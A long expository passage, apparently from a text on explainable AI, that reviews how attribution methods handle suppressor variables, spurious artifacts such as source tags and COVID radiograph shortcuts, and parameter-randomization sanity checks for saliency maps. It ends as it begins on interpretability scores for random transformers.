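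Choosing the size of the neighborhood is also difficult in PatternLocal. A linear surrogate describes a curved model well only in a small neighborhood, but the correction needs one wide enough to show how the noise is correlated. In a small nonlinear example, Gjølbye and colleagues calculate a score of exactly zero for a suppressor, using covariances for the whole data set. But in a very small neighborhood, cases spread almost equally in every direction, so the correlations vanish and the correction leaves the weights unchanged.

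In the linear example, for instance, suppose we weight the cases with the same $Y$ using a bell-shaped neighborhood whose standard deviation is 1. The corrected score of $X_2$ is then −0.4 times that of $X_1$, halfway between the uncorrected −0.8 and the intended 0. The method also needs enough training cases near the input, and the inputs have to line up with one another, as brain scans in a standard position do but holiday photographs do not.

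### Is it wrong to credit a suppressor?

A defender of SHAP can reply that the model does use $X_2$. If we hold $X_1$ fixed, the output falls by 0.8 for each unit increase in $X_2$, so a faithful explanation of the model should include $X_2$. An engineer would want to know this, because if the sensor that measures $X_2$ broke and returned unrelated noise, accuracy would fall from 95.2% to about 78%, which is lower than with $X_1$ alone.

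Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer may want to know these so they can remove the rest. But they object that people want explanations for other purposes, such as discovering risk factors, choosing treatments or checking a model against expert knowledge. A radiologist who sees an irrelevant region highlighted may reject a good model that used the region only to remove noise.

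The reply answers the question about the model but not the one about the world, because $X_2$ does not predict $Y$ even if the explanation is faithful to the model.

Discrimination is harder to classify. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute. Haufe and colleagues point out that this weight may remove the attribute's influence from other features, as when a test score contains a group difference unrelated to job performance. In the numerical example, the output is independent of $X_2$ across the population, yet two people with the same $X_1$ and different values of $X_2$ get different outputs. An auditor who wants equal outcomes between groups might approve of the model, while one who forbids any direct use of the attribute would not. Neither auditor can tell from the attribution alone why the model uses the attribute.

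### Detecting dependence

A table of correlations between pairs of features is a quick first check, but it can miss dependence among three or more. For example, if two independent features have equal variance and a third is their sum, no pair has a correlation above 0.71, yet any two of the features determine the other exactly. Training a model to predict each feature from all the others is a safer check. If the model predicts a feature well, changing that feature alone will probably create unrealistic rows.

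The analyst can also train a classifier to distinguish perturbed rows from real ones. If it does no better than chance on new rows, there is no sign of extrapolation. For the two features with a correlation of 0.95, even a crude rule that labels a row as perturbed when the gap between the two values exceeds 0.95 is right about 75% of the time.

Unusual rows do harm only if the model predicts badly on them, so Borgonovo and colleagues compare the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling. For the housing regression, ordinary shuffling produced a long tail of impossible prices, and their restricted shuffle mostly removed it. A normal-looking distribution is only weak evidence that the predictions are sound, because a forest can give wrong predictions that are all within the usual range. In plots of individual curves, Hooker and Mentch draw a solid line only where the feature's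 value is plausible given the row's other values, so that readers can discount the rest of the curve.

If features overlap heavily, the analyst can shuffle or remove them as a group. For the outcome $X_1+X_2$, removing either feature alone raises the squared error by less than 0.1, but removing both raises it by the full 3.9. The analyst has to choose the groups using knowledge of the data or the correlations, and a group's score doesn't show which of its features the model uses.

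Refitting without a feature avoids extrapolation, but it doesn't reveal whether the feature is a suppressor. Without $X_2$, accuracy falls from 95.2% to 84.1%, so $X_2$ looks useful, and conditional permutation rates it as important for the same reason. Training a model on the suspected feature alone also helps. If the feature is useless alone but improves a model that has the others, it may be a suppressor or one half of an interaction. A model without interaction terms can often distinguish the two, since it can still use $X_2$ to subtract noise but gains nothing from one half of a pure interaction.

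Another check is to compare a feature's partial dependence plot with a curve of the average prediction among real cases at each value of the feature. For the suppressor, the partial dependence plot slopes and the other curve is flat. The pattern is reversed for a feature that the model doesn't use but that correlates with one it does. Interactions can flatten either curve, so two flat curves don't prove that a feature is irrelevant.

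## Can explanations reveal artifacts and errors in the data?

Data sets often contain *spurious signals*, or artifacts, which correlate with the label but have no meaningful connection to the task. Unlike suppressor variables, they correlate with the label on their own. A model that relies on an artifact does well on test data from the same collection, where the artifact is present, and fails where it is absent. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. A faithful explanation of such a model should point to the artifact, and in some well-known cases it did. In controlled tests, however, people rarely rejected a model because of an artifact they had not been told about.

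### Horses, wolves, hips and lungs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognized horses with excellent accuracy. The study explained single predictions with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the model's output backward through the layers and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the output.

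The most relevant pixels for the network were on the horse and its rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier were in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming the picture's source, which nobody had noticed before. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

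The paper that introduced LIME contains another famous example, a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them. LIME highlighted the snow, but Ribeiro and colleagues had planted this fault to see whether explanations would help people notice it. The example therefore doesn't show that LIME can find an artifact nobody expects.

The hip-fracture case did not involve an explanation method. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 17,587 radiographs from a New York hospital system. It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A model could also identify which scanner had produced a radiograph, with an AUC of 1.00.

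A model can easily seem to detect fractures when it only recognizes which scanner took the image. Suppose that 60% of fracture patients and 20% of other patients go to scanner A. If we pair each fracture patient with each other patient, a model that recognizes only the scanner ranks the fracture patient higher in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs, ties in 44% and gets the order wrong in 8%. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.70.

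To remove such cues, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which each fracture case had a similar case without a fracture. Matching by age and sex hardly changed the AUC (0.76). Also matching by body mass index, pain and recent falls reduced it to 0.67. When they added hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, indistinguishable from chance. The scanner was only one of these variables, so the result does not show how much the model relied on it. Another team's hip-fracture model kept its AUC of 0.99 after similar matching, though that team had fewer variables to match on.

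DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined explanations with other evidence. Like many studies early in the pandemic, they trained networks on COVID-19 images from one source and images of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. On radiographs from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

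They also trained a pair of networks, a *generative adversarial network*, to redraw negative radiographs so that they looked positive, and vice versa. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but the side markers often changed too. Finally, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

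In this case the researchers already suspected that the two sources differed, and the maps helped them find out how. Of the four cases, only the horse tag is a clear example of an explanation revealing a problem nobody was looking for.

### A planted background

Famous successes don't show how often explainers miss an artifact. To measure this for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted an artifact in a data set. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the two apart. The network classified pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

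They then tested 15 attribution methods. They scored each map by its *structural similarity* to a mask showing where the importance should be. This measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With a relaxed mask, they got scores from 0.78 to 0.98 and concluded that the methods can identify this kind of artifact.

The conclusion depends partly on the mask. The strict mask assigns all importance to the background. The relaxed mask multiplies the strict one by the explainer's own map of the background without an animal. With the strict mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two scored 0.98 with the relaxed mask. The relaxed mask reasonably avoids penalizing a method for highlighting individual bamboo stems instead of the whole forest. But an explainer that mostly traces edges, regardless of what the model has learned,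 could also score fairly well with it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and said on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3.

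The maps did raise doubts about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants who saw it said the maps did not highlight what they expected, though some still recommended it. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may be specific to the task, since anyone who knows dogs can spot a wrong breed without a map.

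### Mislabeled examples and unfamiliar inputs

Incorrect labels are much harder to see in an attribution. In the same study, Adebayo and colleagues also flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. For each of these pictures, they compared the map from the resulting network with the map from a network trained on the picture with its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 across all methods. Even a user with both maps would see little difference, and in practice users have only one.

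This result makes sense because the explainer receives the picture and the model but not the recorded label. If a picture of a dog is labeled "bird", a network that has memorized the wrong label may base its answer on the same pixels it would use to answer "dog". The map shows which pixels affected the answer, but gives little evidence of whether the answer is correct.

For out-of-distribution inputs, they used Fashion MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They compared maps from a network trained on clothing with maps of the same pictures from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on everyday photographs. With the plain gradient, the maps from the clothing and digit networks looked alike, with a similarity of 0.70, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001. The rank correlations were near zero for most other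 methods too, but reached 0.51 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals.

A normal-looking map is therefore no evidence that the model was trained on this kind of input. Checking the input itself is safer, for example with a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from training data.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew where the artifact was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations can reveal an artifact that the user does not know about. They used radiographs of hands (to estimate bone age), radiographs of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. In each data set, they attached one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical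 stripes, or a blurred background.

To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they defined a *spurious score*. Let $j$ be the class that the signal accompanied in training, and let $x+c$ be image $x$ with the signal $c$ added. The score is

$$P\big(f(x+c)=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big)$$

If a model assigns 1,000 clean images to other classes, and adding the tag moves 900 of them to class $j$, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

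They then compared attribution maps in three ways. The table gives the average similarities for gradient maps of hand radiographs.

| Question | Tag | Blur | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images with the signal, does the spurious model's map match the signal's location? | 0.65 | 0.21 | The method can confirm a known artifact |
| On clean images, do the maps of the spurious and normal models look alike? | 0.37 | 0.28 | Clean images give no warning |
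| On images with the signal, do the two models' maps look alike? | 0.51 | 0.48 | The method may raise a false alarm |

The methods could confirm that a model relied on a visible tag if the user examined tagged images, but they failed to do the same for blur, even when the researchers knew about it. One likely reason is that a pixel map can show which pixels affect a model's output but not which property of those pixels matters. If a map highlighted the whole background, the user would still have to guess that the cue was its sharpness.

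The false alarms are clearest in the dog data. Gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to a map that highlights only the tag when the model relied on the tag, and 0.76 when the model ignored it. A user who took a highlighted tag as proof that the model relied on it would be wrong about the second model.

Some of these alarms may be partly correct, because the spurious score counts only changes of class and a "normal" model may still react slightly to the tag. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) found something similar with recordings of emotional speech. When a model had learned to rely on coughs planted in its training data, explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. For a model trained on the original recordings, the explanation mainly highlighted the word "great" in a happy sentence, but it also gave the cough some importance.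 This may have been correct, since a model trained on few coughs could well be affected by one.

The result for clean images is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a tag or stripes to a user who doesn't already know about them. But the similarity of 0.37 between the maps of the spurious and normal models is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. This difference is of little use to someone who has no second model for comparison. To attribute it to the tag, one would also need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ.

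They tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, the concept test described earlier, detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but missed the blur. It produced fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. If the user tested only medically relevant concepts, such as parts of the wrist, the scores for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. They ranked tagged training images highly for a spurious model, but the user first had to choose a tagged image to explain.

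Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned one of two groups about possible artifacts. The table shows the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
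| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw explanations rated the spurious model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4. The explanations may have made people less confident, but not enough to reject the model. Influential examples did not help at all by this measure, because participants who saw them also rated the normal model 3. Only people who knew about the artifact and had TCAV scores for it clearly rejected the spurious model.

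### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favorable conclusion by replacing the human user with a classifier. They worked with computer-generated shapes and three artifacts: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced each explanation. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, so 0.5 is chance.

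Integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and about 0.99 or higher on three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was nearly as accurate on images from an unrelated class that lacked the artifact. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that a person could use to identify which kind of network had produced them.

They also criticize the similarity measures in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. In a simulation with artificial explanations, a perfect heatmap scored 1.00 for matching a known artifact, but noise scored 0.965. Their own measure gave the perfect heatmap 0.82 and the noise 0.51, which correctly shows that the noise was useless. The similarity measures also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't show whether a heatmap is more useful than a list of influential examples.

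The two studies are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person with one model would notice a problem, whereas Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanation contains any information about it. Cardozo and colleagues got a more positive answer partly because their classifier learned from 140 networks, each labeled by whether it relied on the artifact. To produce those labels, somebody had to choose the artifact and plant it. A hospital that doesn't suspect its tags can't build such a training set, although it could build one for a list of common artifacts and test its model for those. A classifier trained on squares and stripes might not recognize reliance on a different artifact, and computer-generated shapes are also much simpler than radiographs.

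### Artifacts in foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. If it relies on an artifact, every application built on it may too. Many foundation models learn without labels, so there is no class prediction to explain. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) instead explained the similarity between a model's representations of two images. Their method divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image.

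They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images. A COVID-19 classifier built on this model had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. But it classified every image from one source correctly and wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images from the other. The explanations suggested that these errors arose because PubMedCLIP represented COVID-positive radiographs as similar based on the text annotations they had in common. This analysis did not require knowing which source an image came from.

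Kauffmann and colleagues found artifacts in general-purpose models too. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, treated pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every picture in a truck-sorting task lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, ignored the logo, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences to the training methods as well as the data. Text often helps to match a picture with its caption, so CLIP learns to rely on text.

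They also examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects and found an artifact of a kind that pixel maps tend to miss. Part of the detector's score came from irrelevant background pixels. They then expressed the explanation in terms of frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes, and found that the detector was relying on very fine detail. When they switched to a better method of resizing the images, which removes some of that detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Using frequencies might also help detect the blur that the attribution maps missed, since blur also removes fine detail.

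### Searching for unknown artifacts automatically

Looking at explanations one by one is inefficient if few examples contain the artifact. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest performed no better than chance (47.5%) on test sentences with that word. Explanations could reveal the fault, but fewer than 3.3% of the examples contained the artifact. At that rate, someone who reads ten random explanations has at most a 29% chance of seeing a relevant case, and would have to read about 90 for a 95% chance. Many user studies avoid this difficulty by showing people only examples with the artifact.

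Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups explanations so that a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of maps:

1. Calculate a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Cluster the heatmaps by similarity, using a technique that also indicates how many distinct groups there are.
3. Look at examples from each cluster and decide whether the model's strategy is valid.

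For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse pictures fell into four clusters. In one cluster the classifier relied on horses and riders, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it relied on the source tag, with one cluster for portrait pictures and one for landscape. SpRAy also showed that the neural network, which had seemed sound, recognized some airplanes by the padding added at the borders to make pictures square. In airplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

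Later work found limits to clustering. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label which images contained an artifact, in order to correct the model. They report that it worked poorly with complex features and when very few examples broke the link between artifact and label. The second limitation is serious because a strong link also leads a model to rely on the artifact. Correction methods based on explanations still generally outperformed the alternatives in their tests.

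Other recent methods generate the hypotheses themselves. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes superficial patterns in a text data set, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. The method keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For example, in a standard data set of sentence pairs, the odds that the sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high if the word "never" appears.

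An association in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. To test whether it does, Ravuru and Srivastava use a second language model to rewrite examples, removing the pattern while preserving the meaning, and measure how much the prediction changes. The language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentence pairs, relied on only six. In a test on sentiment, they found patterns in the data but none that the model used. The method depends on accurate rewriting, which a third language model checks. By default, the rewriting also removes several patterns at once if they occur together, so an effect attributed to one pattern may come from another.

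For models that match images with text, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, compare the images that a model ranks highest for a query with the whole collection. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects and attributes from the captions. If an attribute $e$ appears in a share $p_{\text{top}}(e)$ of the top images and a share $p_{\text{all}}(e)$ of all images, the association is

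$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

In a search of a set of faces for the word "good", one model favored smiling people. For the query "person", it ranked Asian women and men higher than their share of the set would predict, by 19 and 17 percentage points respectively. In a second set of faces, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction as in the first.

The captioning model may have its own biases, so Parent and colleagues calculated their effect. Suppose that it mentions an attribute in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. The expected measured difference is then

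$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12. The measured difference is too small, but its sign is correct whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. This assumes that the error rates are the same among the top images as in the rest of the collection. If the captioning model is more likely to write "smiling" about the faces that the other model ranks highly, the measured difference can be too large or have the wrong sign. The method also can't find artifacts that captions never mention, which may include a small tag or a slight blur.

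*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for artifacts inside a network instead. It maps the concepts that an image classifier encodes and the connections between them, then flags any concept that the network uses for a class but that rarely appears with that class in unbiased data. Its two example classes are freight cars and hummingbirds. All of these methods reduce the work of searching, but someone still has to decide whether an association is spurious. If a model links hummingbirds with flowers, for example, the link may be an artifact or a useful clue, depending on where people will use the model.

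### Testing the suspicion and the data

The most direct way to test a suspected artifact is to add it to some inputs, remove it from others, and measure how the predictions change. DeGrave and colleagues showed why this test needs a control. Any edit can make an image look unnatural, so the effect of swapping a marker means little unless it is compared with the effect of swapping an ordinary patch of the same size. It also helps to record changes in the predicted probability as well as the predicted class, because an effect that is small on most images may matter for those near the decision threshold.

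Testing on data from another source can reveal a problem even when no one suspects a particular artifact, as it did for the COVID-19 models. A drop in performance can have other causes, such as a different definition of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting only the images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and performance still dropped. A model can also pass the external test while using a shortcut, if the shortcut works in both sources. DeGrave and colleagues' networks, for example, could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either source, and either could serve as a shortcut if it is related to the diagnosis in both.

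Matched test sets, like those in the hip-fracture study, can catch this kind of shortcut, but only when it involves recorded variables. Matching also shrinks the test set. Badgeley and colleagues had 5,970 test radiographs, and the fully matched set contained 411.

Developers can also test the data for shortcuts before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each check for one kind of shortcut. If a network that checks for sharpness can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative images, the data set contains a sharpness shortcut. This test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The test can miss shortcuts that the networks don't check for.

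The best way to find incorrect labels is to look at the labels themselves. A common method is to train a model on part of the data, find the remaining examples where its confident prediction contradicts the label, and have an expert check those first. If the model relies on an artifact, though, the examples to check will also include correctly labeled ones that lack it, such as horses without a source tag. Another option is to use influence functions. Idahl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the training labels and used influence functions to help find the flipped labels. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool that summarizes a large data set and suggests which images to review by hand.

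## Would the tool give a similar explanation for an untrained model?

An explanation can reveal an artifact only if it depends on what the model has learned. Some saliency maps hardly depend on this. They look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but they look much the same when the network's weights are random. Researchers who study language models have found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders.

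### The parameter randomization test

An edge detector is a classical tool that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model and no training data, yet its output for a photograph of a bird can look a lot like a saliency map for the label "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that separates the two:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
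2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

By the end of the randomization, the network's predictions are worthless, so an explanation of them should have changed. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized each layer separately, leaving the others intact. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it can memorize but can't use to classify new images. If an explanation of CT scans stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

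The plain gradient passed these tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals, failed. Its maps showed no change in any network or data set, no matter how many layers were random. When the network had learned shuffled labels, the map still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit.

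The architecture accounts for part of this. The early layers of an image network slide small filters across the picture. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a minimal network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The network sets the filter's negative outputs to zero and adds up the rest, so the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose nearby output is positive. In a uniform region, such as a clear sky, the pattern of positive outputs is the same around every pixel and the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter weights are random.

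### Why positive-only methods ignore the top layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same failure in a whole family of methods, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Many of these methods pass only positive relevance from each layer to the one below. The map is then a product of matrices without negative entries:

$$r_0=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,r_n$$

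Here $r_n$ is the relevance at the output, $r_0$ is the map, and each $Z^+$ gives the share of a neuron's relevance that goes to each neuron below it.

Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and that each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 30% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After five layers they are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). Each layer mixes the relevance of the two neurons, so the two explanations become almost identical. Passing relevance through many layers amounts to multiplying many matrices, and Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such products converge to a matrix that maps every input to the same direction. Randomizing the top layers only changes the starting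 point, so it hardly affects the final map.

Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees, so two vectors at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, was the only method of this family that passed. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, it failed too. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. It sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, so it is not a simple product of matrices. Earlier theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel suggests that it partly reconstructs the input image.

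Sixt and colleagues used a positive-only version of LRP to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one picture, and the two maps were practically the same. Such a map may mark the animals correctly, but it can't show why the network chose one label over the other. Not every version of LRP has this fault. The version equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input does not converge. It helps to confirm a map by other means, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for the source tag on horse pictures.

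### Signs, noise and the order of randomization

The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. In Adebayo and colleagues' maps, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when the ranking included sign, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

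The similarity comes from the picture, because integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the pixel values (if the baseline is black). Suppose that a fifth of the pixels have the value 1 and the rest are black, with the value 0. If we multiply this picture by two independent sets of normally distributed random weights, the two products are uncorrelated, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.58 because both are zero wherever the picture is black.

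*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations, both visually and by measurement. *A Note about* (2018), a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who helped to invent integrated gradients, showed that the signed scores do change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then reported the comparison with both signed and absolute values. An analyst who uses signed scores can therefore treat integrated gradients as having passed the test, but many published heatmaps show only absolute values, and those may still look similar for an untrained network.

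A second dispute concerns structural similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that it rewards noise. If we ignore small constants and differences in average brightness, the measure for maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

Suppose both maps have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, so that their similarity is 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 4 to each map lowers the similarity to 1/(5 + 5) = 0.1. The noise makes the explanation worse but improves its score on the randomization test. An explainer that returned pure noise would score best. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass the test so easily.

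Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing from the top down, because the lower layers keep what they learned. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the lake relevant. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as large as the other's. By their formula, when the strong group raises the output, the weak group raises it by more only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have *skip connections*, which copy signals past a layer. Randomizing one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, left its outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should also have stayed similar.

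The result can depend on which layers researchers shuffle. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports scores for one explainer on one pair of images. At one layer, the correlation with the original map was 0.92 when the researchers shuffled only that layer, 0.02 when they shuffled layers from the top down, and −0.18 when they shuffled them from the bottom up.

Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to invent LRP, were prompted by a conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on randomization, but they are better than the gradient methods at finding regions whose removal lowers the prediction. Both results can be true because, in a photograph with one central object, a map that traces the object will find important regions even if it does not depend on the top layer.

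They don't dispute that an explanation should change when the model does. They recommend using the test to check whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, since the noise example shows that lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

### When the task hides the difference

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task can make a good explainer fail this test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and so may a correct map for a network with random weights that responds to ink. A match between the two maps therefore doesn't show that the explainer ignores the model.

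They designed tasks in which the right map is known and differs from the obvious one. In one, they joined a photograph from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. The trained network classified about 77% of new pairs correctly. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both halves for a random network. In another task, the network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing, and guided backpropagation again gave different maps for the trained and random networks.

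So guided backpropagation does not ignore the model entirely. This could be consistent with the earlier failures if training on these tasks changes the lower layers, to which the method does respond. The new tasks don't refute the theory or the tests on single photographs, which concern the method's weak response to the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld also accept the basic principle, but they worry that nearly every method passes a carefully designed test, so the test can't help anyone choose between methods.

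### A cheaper version of the test

The full test is slow, because it needs a new set of maps after every layer. Hedström and colleagues proposed a shorter version that randomizes the whole network once and compares how complex the maps are. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

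where $\xi$ is a measure of complexity such as entropy, which is high when a map spreads importance over many pixels. If the entropy is 8 for the trained network and 10 for the random one, the score is 0.25. *REPEAT* (2024), which uses this version to save computing time, explains the reasoning: a map for a trained network should be focused, and one for a random network should look random.

This removes the reward for noise, because an explainer that always returns noise has the same complexity in both cases and scores about zero. But it assumes that the trained network's map should be simpler, which may be wrong if the network uses evidence from all over the image, as one that recognizes textures might. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists the randomization test among current metrics and notes that it can be used with any kind of explanation for which a similarity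 measure exists.

### Readable features in random language models

With a sparse autoencoder, the explanation is a set of labels for the entries in its sparse list, which researchers call *latents*. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual scores for those labels depend on the language model having learned anything. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.)

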